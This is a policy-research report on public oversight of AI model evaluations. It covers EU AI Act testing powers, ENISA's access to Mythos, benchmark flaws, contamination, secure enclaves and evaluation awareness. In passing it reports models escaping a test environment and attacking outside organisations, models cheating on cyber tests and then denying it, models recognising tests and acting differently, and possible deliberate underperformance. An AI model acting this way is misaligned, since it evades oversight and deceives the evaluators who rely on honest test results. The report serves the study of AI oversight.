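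Companies have considerable discretion over both exceptions. They run the quick benchmarks themselves, and the results can remove the need for a thorough test. Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the leading models, so the exception for a failed search for an evaluator could also apply often.

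The duties of companies that have not signed the Code are less clear. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission bases this duty on Article 55(1)(b), which requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention outside evaluators. Meta could therefore argue that it can comply without them.

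The AI Office is also trying to influence who does the outside testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a proposal for scoring evaluators, which the office presented to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators would need to be expert in the danger they are testing for and free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A company could still choose its evaluator, but the AI Office might give little weight to one that was not independent of the company.

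The AI Office plans another workshop for January 2027, on "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks when a company should be able to redact or delay the evaluators' report, and whether the report should show if the redacted material affects its conclusions. METR's investigation at Anthropic raised the same questions, and METR and Anthropic had to settle them privately.

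### When the AI Office can test a model itself

The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an official evaluation. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can then evaluate a model:

- to check whether a company complies with the Act, if the information the company supplied under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel

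The AI Office must therefore request information before it tests for compliance, but not before it investigates a systemic risk.

The Commission gets access to the model by sending the company a request that states its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Christoph gives the maximum fine under the Act as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would be more than €9 billion. But 3% is only about 11 days' revenue, and a company might rather pay that than reveal something that could keep its best model off the market for months. The stronger threat is probably the AI Office's power under Article 93 to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

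Before it requests access, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The dialogue could improve the evaluation, for the same reason that UK AISI asks to see developers' own test results. It also gives the company advance notice, and Article 92 sets no time limit for the talks.

The AI Office's power to evaluate models under Article 92 is weakest before a model's release, when test results are most useful. The EU AI Act's definitions, shown alongside the article on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could therefore argue that Article 92 does not cover a model it has only used internally. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers already disagree about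 whether the Act covers pre-release testing. If the exclusion applies, UK AISI can test some models earlier through voluntary agreements than the AI Office can by law.

### What access the Commission can demand

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the technical means, the parts of the model it needs, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds, so a company cannot comply with a connection too slow for serious testing. Depending on the purpose of the evaluation, access may include:

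- an API, the kind of connection through which customers' software uses a model
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test
- every level of access that the company gives its own employees

The company must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. This rule would probably let the Commission demand a "helpful-only" model if the company's employees could use one, though the regulation does not mention such models. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging where the integrity or confidentiality of the test requires it. UK AISI asks developers for much the same things, but developers can refuse.

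Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. In an Article 92 evaluation, the Commission has design authority because it chooses the tests and interprets the results. It also gains much of the infrastructure authority that the designers of Uhura lacked, because the company cannot lawfully withdraw access when it dislikes the questions.

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation sets a minimum for elicitation, prescribes a scoring method, or requires the Commission to register its plan in advance or publish the results. This flexibility lets officials replace a test that has become too easy for models. It also means the Commission could use its legal powers to run a poor evaluation, and the public might not find out.

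### Who can run the tests

The Commission can use its own staff or appoint independent experts. It normally finds experts through a public call and may keep a list of people it can appoint without a further selection procedure. It can also use the EU's procurement rules or directly appoint a member of the Scientific Panel. Appointing a panel member is the quickest route if a dangerous model has just come out.

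Experts must be independent of every AI provider, not only the one whose model they are testing. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether it has appointed the expert to evaluate models before, presumably because an expert who depends on Commission contracts may try to please the Commission. The regulation does not list any connections that automatically disqualify an expert, but every expert must declare their interests.

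Applying these rules strictly would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience. Developers control access to unreleased models, so evaluators usually learn to test them under agreements with developers. METR, for example, might have trouble qualifying for an official evaluation in 2027 after its work at Anthropic. Applying the rules leniently would make skilled testers easier to find, but a company could then dispute an unwelcome result by attacking the tester.

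A company can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information or whose changed circumstances cast serious doubt on their independence.

### How the rules protect secrets

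Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain appropriate security throughout their appointment. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. Security matters most for model weights, which a thief could copy.

More detailed rules apply once the Commission opens proceedings that may lead to a fine. It can require a company to identify its business secrets, justify each claim, and supply a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If the company does not comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission decides to disclose something over the company's objection, the company gets at least a week's notice.

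The company under investigation can see the documents cited in the preliminary findings, with other parties' secrets removed. Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, apart from the authorities' internal papers, but may not pass it on to the company that hired them. The company has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

In METR's case, Anthropic decided what to remove from the public report. In EU proceedings, a company can claim that information is secret, but the Commission decides whether to accept the claim. The public may still see no more, because these rules mainly govern what the company and its advisers can read. The benefit is that an official who is free to act on the evidence has seen it unredacted.

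### The Scientific Panel

On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel for renewable two-year terms. Their work covers systemic risks, model classification and evaluation methods, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts, most of them academics, chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

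The panel can help start an evaluation, though it does not run a testing laboratory. If a simple majority approves, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that names the provider and sets out the facts and reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request changes. An alert does not oblige the Commission to do any of these. If a third of the panel's members (20 people) support it, the panel can also have one of them seek information from a company.

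An alert from the panel would make it harder for a company to dismiss an evaluation as political. This is especially true for American companies, because the US president accuses the EU of targeting US firms. But outside academics may have little evidence about a model until someone shows it to them. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, but these incidents were already public.

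### Whether the AI Office has opened an evaluation

By early December 2026, the Commission had not opened an Article 92 evaluation of OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies under the closest scrutiny after incidents during their own tests. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations.

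The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, asking about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

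Her second remark is a good argument for regulators to do more than request information. A company can answer every question honestly and still omit a danger it has not noticed, as Anthropic could have done during the eleven months when its classifier had a gap. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

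Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission can test a model without opening formal proceedings, and the proceedings could lead to a fine without any official testing. The spokesperson's statement covered only these two companies. No evaluation of another company has become public, though the rules do not require the Commission to announce one.

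Staffing may be one reason for the caution. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. The research group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. The AI Office could appoint outside experts to run the tests, but its own staff would still have to choose the question, check the work and defend the conclusion against a company's lawyers.

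### How ENISA got access to Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos models are the closest thing to a practical test of the new powers. Anthropic announced the first one in April 2026 and let UK AISI test it, but not the EU. By mid-May the Commission had met with the company four or five times without getting access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes him as promising that the Commission would ensure it got access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August.

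In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a place in Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted organisations. They then spent months negotiating the terms. One difficulty, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The American export controls in June caused further delay. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but said the agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

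Reports differ on whether the EU used its legal powers to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The Next Web presents the access as one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work, and says Article 55 lets regulators examine models. But that power comes from Article 92, and Article 55 instead imposes duties on companies. The Next Web also discusses the access as a voluntary arrangement. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Regnier attributes the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentions no formal request.

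The evidence strongly suggests an agreement rather than legal compulsion. Anthropic made its offer through a company programme, two months before the Commission could compel anything. The recipient was ENISA, which has no power of its own under Article 92. In December the Commission still said it had sent Anthropic only requests for information, although that statement concerned the summer's incidents.

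The prospect of legal power may still have helped secure access. Anthropic knew from May that the Commission might demand access after 2 August, and ENISA got the model within six weeks of that date. But Washington's restrictions had also eased by then, and the Commission has not said whether its pressure made a difference. OpenAI had offered the Commission a cyber model in May without a comparable dispute, and ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September. Both companies faced the same law, so legal power cannot explain the difference between them.

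UK AISI's experience also suggests that legal power mattered less than a company's willingness and American policy. UK AISI cannot compel companies to provide models, yet it tested the first Mythos model months before ENISA got a Mythos model. According to a person familiar with the matter, UK AISI did not get version 5.1 either.

ENISA also received much less access than the Commission could demand. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* states that ENISA may use the model only for defensive purposes, such as finding software flaws so they can be fixed. This work is valuable, but it does not measure how much the model would help an attacker. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA has, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model's safeguards are on.

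The Commission could try to use Article 92 to get version 5.1. It would need one of the two legal grounds, and Anthropic might argue that a model released so narrowly is not on the EU market. If the US government also barred the company from sharing the model abroad, Anthropic would have to break either an American order or a European one, and the threat of an EU fine might not change which one it broke.

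The Commission would also need a secure place to run the tests, particularly if it demanded a model's weights. It is developing a secure testing platform with its Joint Research Centre. The platform is due by the end of 2026 and is part of a wider plan with ENISA for access to advanced models.

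## How public involvement can raise or lower the quality of evaluations

The Commission's powers could give its testers access to a model, but even a public body with legal authority, the model's weights and a secure laboratory can ask the wrong questions. Public involvement can also improve one aspect of a test while damaging another. For example, keeping DualChem's questions secret prevents models from being trained on them, but it also prevents independent review.

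### Six components of quality

Six properties matter most in a test that is meant to inform a decision about a dangerous model:

- validity: whether the test measures the risk it is meant to measure
- reliability: whether repeating the test, or changing a detail that should not matter, gives the same result
- strength of elicitation: how close the testers get to the model's full ability
- resistance to training on the test: whether developers can raise or lower the score by training on the questions, on purpose or by accident
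- comparability: whether the same score means the same thing for two developers' models
- timeliness: whether the result arrives while someone can still act on it

Few tests do well on all six. A multiple-choice benchmark is fast and easy to repeat, but it may reveal little about what a novice could do in a laboratory. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues came much closer to the real danger, but developers had released newer models before its results came out.

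### What two reviews found wrong with existing benchmarks

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified the benchmarks by hand and treat their counts as signs of trends rather than precise measurements.

| Finding | Number of benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Test only known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
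| Rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Test single exchanges, not longer conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Base definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| State which risks they leave out | 72 | 34% |
| Distinguish between levels of severity | 36 | 17% |

A pass rate does not measure how often a model would fail in real use. To estimate that, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the model's failure rate on a type of query by that type's share of real queries. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on hateful prompts. Hateful queries were also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. The expected number of failures per million queries was therefore about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hate, a factor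 of six. This calculation ignores severity, so it is of little use for biological weapons, where a single failure could be catastrophic.

In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 studies, published from 2014 to 2024, that criticised AI benchmarks. The problems, which they sorted into nine groups, include poor documentation, test questions in training data, failure to separate real differences from noise, and scores only weakly connected to the concept they are supposed to measure. They also found that companies game results and that commercial competition rewards record scores over broader social concerns. Because they selected studies for being critical, their review can show what goes wrong but not how often.

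Neither review set out to compare benchmarks by who designed them, so these numbers don't show the effect of public involvement. Some of the faults seem to depend on the designer. A public body has no model to sell, so it has less reason to choose flattering tests or publish only the best result. Other faults would probably remain if a public body designed the tests. Fixed questions and single exchanges are popular because they are cheap, and a public body may have less money than a leading developer. Officials, like developers, also don't know which risks remain undiscovered.

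A public body can also correct some faults without designing a test. A regulator could require every evaluation report to state which risks the test leaves out, something two-thirds of the benchmarks fail to do. NIST has tried to improve the statistics by distinguishing accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). A model that solves the same 8 of 20 tasks every time has an accuracy of exactly 40% on that set, but policymakers usually need its accuracy on the wider population, which is far less certain.

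### Four ways to improve a test

Classified information about threats could make a test more valid. Officials may know at which step past weapons programmes failed, or which kinds of software flaw foreign hackers exploit. A developer working from published research could easily choose a task that real attackers can skip. Secret evidence may be the best way to meet Barnett and Thiergart's condition that the tested task be necessary for the harm.

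The list of warning signs that NNSA wrote for Anthropic is a good public example of a government contributing its knowledge. The benefit is plausible but unmeasured, because neither organisation has published a comparison with a classifier built without the list. Developers also have private knowledge that governments lack, such as records of how people use their models, and joint design could draw on what both sides know.

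Held-out questions protect a test against contamination, which occurs when test questions get into a model's training data. Someone may have posted the questions online, or the developer may have recorded them when a tester sent them to the model. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a set of tasks, but a quarter of the tasks were in its training data and it always gets those right. Its expected score is

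0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55

or 55%, which would put it above a 50% threshold that it should have stayed below.

In a test of dangerous abilities, accidental contamination tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a test of good behaviour, it tends to make the model look better behaved than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse only the requests in the test. A developer could also deliberately train a model to underperform on specific tasks, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep evaluations secret from developers.

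Contamination, in which benchmark data leaks into a model's training data, is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of it in roughly half of the 31 models covered, and another in which it inflated scores more for larger models. A developer can keep its test questions out of the training data, but outsiders have to trust that it has done so. Public bodies can offer better assurance, and both DualChem and NIST's new testing programme use held-out data for this reason.

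CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, shows how hard it can be to interpret a gap between secret and public test results. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), from the Russian-language site takoekino.pro, reports that two of CAISI's nine benchmarks were secret and that DeepSeek trailed by most on those two. On one cybersecurity test it scored about 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. On a public science test it scored 90%, one point below Claude Opus 4.6. Contamination of the public tests would produce this pattern, but so would a model that was good at science and bad at hacking. CAISI could find out which explanation is right by writing new science questions of equal difficulty and checking whether DeepSeek's score fell.

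Giving every developer the same test would make results easier to compare, and a public body is better placed than any one company to arrange this. But identical questions don't guarantee a fair comparison. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five widely used benchmark suites on 26 small models. For four of the suites, they scored safe answers as 1, harmful answers as 0, and ambiguous or irrelevant answers as 0.5. A model that produced only nonsense would therefore average 0.5, the same as a model that gave safe answers half the time and harmful answers the other half.

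Ambiguous answers were so common that counting them differently substantially changed the models' rankings. On the fifth suite, which was multiple-choice, one model scored near zero because it often wrote something like "Okay" instead of choosing a letter. Leading models are far larger and should have less trouble following instructions, but they also respond differently from one another to the same prompt. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts chosen because they drew out an ability in one model could perform near chance on others.

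An official test should use the same tasks and scoring for every model, but let testers adapt their prompts to each one within the same computing budget. Somebody then has to judge whether the testers tried equally hard with each model, which leaves some room for dispute.

Fixing the method before anyone knows the results prevents testers from choosing whichever result they like best. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and published the best version's score. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would have been about four points too high on average.

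UK AISI's preregistration guards against this, and the registration that Thurnherr and colleagues propose would extend the protection to developers' tests. Registration does not fix a badly designed test. Even when testers can't write the prompts until they have the model, they can set the number of attempts, the computing budget and the stopping rule in advance, and label anything they try later as exploratory.

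### Hiding a test from the company that runs the model

Held-out questions are hard to keep secret when the developer runs the model. A tester normally sends each question to the company's servers. Encryption protects the question on the way, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the company can read and store it. The company may promise not to, but the tester has no good way to check. Because of this risk, the organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*).

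Bucknall and colleagues call this a problem of mutual privacy. Let P_D be the information that the developer wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. Let P_E and R_D be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need the model's internal workings or a version without safeguards. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, and the easiest way to get it is to watch the test, which reveals the questions.

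To solve the problem, the evaluator would need proof that it was testing the right version of the model and that nobody was recording its questions. The developer would need proof that its weights could not leak and that the evaluator was running only the agreed test. Giving the evaluator the weights would protect the questions but expose a very valuable model. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which a company has given an outside evaluator a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark. A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets, but both sides would have to trust it.

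A secure enclave can keep the developer's model and the evaluator's questions private during a test. It is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks that this fingerprint matches the software it expects. The developer then sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, releases only the results they agreed to share, and then shuts down.

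The first trial, in 2024, involved UK AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose. The participants used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of data as stand-ins for real secrets, according to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The process took about 28 minutes. Moving the material and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. In March 2026 CAISI agreed to work with OpenMined on similar methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

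In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported what they believe was the first such test with real secrets on both sides. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from the AILuminate benchmark's reserve, which no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, a non-profit evaluator, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute, a government testing body, also tested the model with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore, and kept those prompts secret from Google.

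That protection still depended partly on trusting Google. The company could not remove all of its proprietary code from the enclave, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran there. The test also ran in Google's cloud, and a Google service verified the chip's fingerprint. The model ran on a single graphics processor, while the largest models will need clusters of them.

The method also suits fixed lists of questions better than elicitation by trial and error, because both sides have to approve new code. At 28 minutes for each approval, twenty revisions would take more than nine hours. A cyberattack task that requires the open internet would be even harder to run, because an enclave has to restrict outgoing messages to keep its contents secret.

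Hiding a test from the developer can also weaken it. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that better access and information could give evaluators much of this benefit, though evaluators might waste time rediscovering what the company already knows. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to help the testers get the most out of the model on practice questions, and for the testers to then run the secret questions alone.

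### How public involvement can make a test worse

A public body with too few staff or too little computing power will tend to underestimate what models can do. UK AISI estimated models' ability on cyber tasks at two computing budgets. An agency limited to the smaller budget would report a seventh of the ability found with the larger one, and people might believe its figure over a developer's higher one because of its official status.

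Even a well-funded agency may draw out less of a model's ability than the developer does, because it has worked with the model for weeks instead of months. When their scores for a dangerous ability differ, the higher one is usually the better guide, since too little effort can only hide an ability. But testers first have to rule out contamination and cheating, which can inflate scores. They have to check the logs themselves, because the models that UK AISI caught cheating admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026).

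Official tests may also change too slowly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by early November. A test that took a regulator a year to draft, consult on and approve could be several versions out of date before anyone used it. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of each benchmark and revising it regularly, and some benchmarks already repeat their human evaluations every two months. A law can allow regular revision by naming the risk and the responsible body but leaving out the test questions. Frequent revision makes old and new scores harder to compare, though testers can reduce the problem by carrying some questions over from each version to the next.

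If every developer relies on one official test, they all miss the dangers that test misses. Suppose five developers each have a test that misses 30% of dangers, and the tests' errors are independent. All five would miss the same danger with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. Suppose they then replace their tests with a better official one that misses only 10%. Each developer would be less likely to miss a danger, but the probability that all five would miss it would rise to 10%.

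The real advantage of separate tests is smaller than calculated, because developers read the same research and probably overlook many of the same things. Most of the 210 benchmarks cover known risks, which suggests this overlap. The calculation is still a good reason to require an official test in addition to the companies' own tests rather than in place of them.

Secrecy makes all these faults harder to correct. The paper by Yu and colleagues lists violent content as 0.79% of real queries and sexual content as 5.93%, but its results for these two categories are correct only if the two figures are swapped. Any reader can find this discrepancy by recalculating the results from the inputs in the same table. Nobody outside CAISI can check its secret benchmarks in this way.

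A public body can allow some outside scrutiny without publishing its whole test. It could publish a few sample questions, release questions as it retires them, and ask another country's testing body to review the rest. UK AISI and CAISI already work together closely enough to make such a review realistic. For questions that reveal how to build a weapon, review by another body would be the only option.

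### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves differently, the test results no longer show how it behaves in ordinary use. Some carmakers caused a similar problem when they programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Li and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI, gave 12 models a mixture of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the probability that it will rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Models may notice tests less often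 when nobody asks them.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

Awareness of being tested does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

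The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of the gap. When a model correctly guessed that it was supposed to heed warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, it made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models are too few to support a general rule.

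In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the blogger peralice added a sentence to one artificial task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, but it suggests that a test could make one model look worse than it is and another look better. If so, evaluators can't simply add a fixed correction to their scores.

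According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic has acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, and that a model could underperform on purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Refusing was more honest than publishing a meaningless score, but it left people who had to make decisions about the model without the assessment.

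Tests written by governments also have this limit. Held-out questions don't help much, because a model can recognise artificial details in a question it has never seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seemed real to one generation of models may look obviously fake to the next. Developers have an advantage because they can build tests from real conversations. OpenAI does this with de-identified conversations, but its models can still detect inconsistencies in simulated tool responses.

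*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. Testers need access to a model's internals to use this possible remedy. The Commission can legally demand that access, while UK AISI has to ask for it.

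### The missing comparison

No published study has compared a developer-designed evaluation with a jointly designed one on the same model under controlled conditions. The claim that shared design produces better tests therefore rests on arguments about incentives, secrecy and skill, and on individual cases.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes closest to a direct comparison of government and developer results. DeepSeek's own report put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months older, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The difference fits the theory that developers overstate their own models' abilities, but CAISI used different tests, may have elicited weaker performance from the model, and belongs to a government with an interest in showing that American companies are ahead. CAISI also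 concluded that the Chinese models were falling further behind, while an independent index showed a fairly steady gap.

Even a clear result from that comparison would provide little evidence about safety testing. A company has a reason to exaggerate its model's capabilities if it wants customers, but to understate the model's dangers if it wants to avoid new safeguards. The comparison also set a developer's test against a government's test, so it doesn't cover tests that the two design together.

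A proper study of how public involvement affects the quality of evaluations would give two teams the same model, the same harm to investigate, and equal access, time and computing power. One team would come from the developer and the other would include public officials. Both would register their methods, and a third group would check their conclusions against a slower and more realistic test, such as a laboratory trial. The study would have to cover several models and teams, because a single pair of teams could differ in skill. UK AISI asks developers for their own test results, so it may already have some of the data for a rougher comparison.

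## What other industries show about regulators and test design

Pollution auditing has a controlled comparison, which AI evaluation lacks, and regulators in several other industries have helped design tests for decades. In those industries, one regulator changed its mind about a test it had approved, a company cheated on a public test, and there was a dispute over how much of a test to keep secret.

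### Nine auditing regimes compared

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares how nine industries audit risky products and systems. Eight of the regimes are American, and the ninth is the EU's for large online platforms. The researchers wanted to find out when public bodies audit directly and when they leave it to private firms, so that governments could apply the same reasoning to AI.

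They divided each audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then ranked the regimes by how many of these steps the regulator takes part in, and by how much it leaves to others. They also rated the conditions in each industry as low, medium or high, using public data as stand-ins. Four of these conditions make up what they call "criticality":

- harm to outsiders, based on the likelihood and impact of a relevant accident in the UK's National Risk Register
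- uncertainty about the risk, based on the length of the industry's international standards and the share still being written
- cost of verification, based on how invasive the test is, from a desk check to an experiment in real use
- sensitivity of information, based on the strictest secrecy rules that apply to it

| Regime | Harm to outsiders | Uncertainty | Cost of verification | Sensitivity | Rank for public involvement |
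|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | High | Medium | Medium | High | 1 |
| Aircraft safety | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 3 |
| Large online platforms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 4 |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | Medium | Low | Low | High | 5 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | High | Low | Low | High | 6 |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 7 |
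| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 8 |
| Credit ratings | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 9 |

Public bodies were more involved where criticality was higher. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the average of the four ratings has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with public involvement, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Public bodies were also more involved in concentrated markets, probably because a regulator can inspect a few nuclear operators but not every maker of radio devices.

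The ratings are rough. Stein and colleagues list the same impact and likelihood for the accidents that represent medical software and online platforms, yet rate the harm high for medical software and low for online platforms. Changing medical software to low reduces the correlation to about 0.8, so the overall pattern holds. Sensitivity alone predicts little, since radio devices rate high on it but rank seventh, while medical software rates low and ranks third.

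For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information, or need more than ordinary access to the model. They suggest that the testing team could include officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Private auditors under public oversight could handle simple benchmarks and most audits of a company's governance and security.

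Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the US would need hundreds of public staff for this work. They based this partly on the staffing of other regulators, scaled up to match the revenue of the American AI industry, which they put at $25 billion. The method is fragile, because it turns about 40 people working on nuclear cybersecurity into 1,250 to 2,000 for AI. A more direct estimate, based on answers from 11 practitioners, is that expert red teaming of a single model could soon need 10 to 100 people for a month. The EU AI Office began enforcement with 36 people.

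The study can't show that public involvement makes audits better. Stein and colleagues say they measured neither effectiveness nor causes. They assumed that a regime works well when the auditor suits the conditions, and recommended auditors who would suit AI. But a government may take over an audit because of a famous disaster, or because officials already have the expertise, without doing it any better than a private firm would. Heavy public involvement also doesn't prevent serious failures. The American aviation regime, which ranks second for public involvement, certified the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

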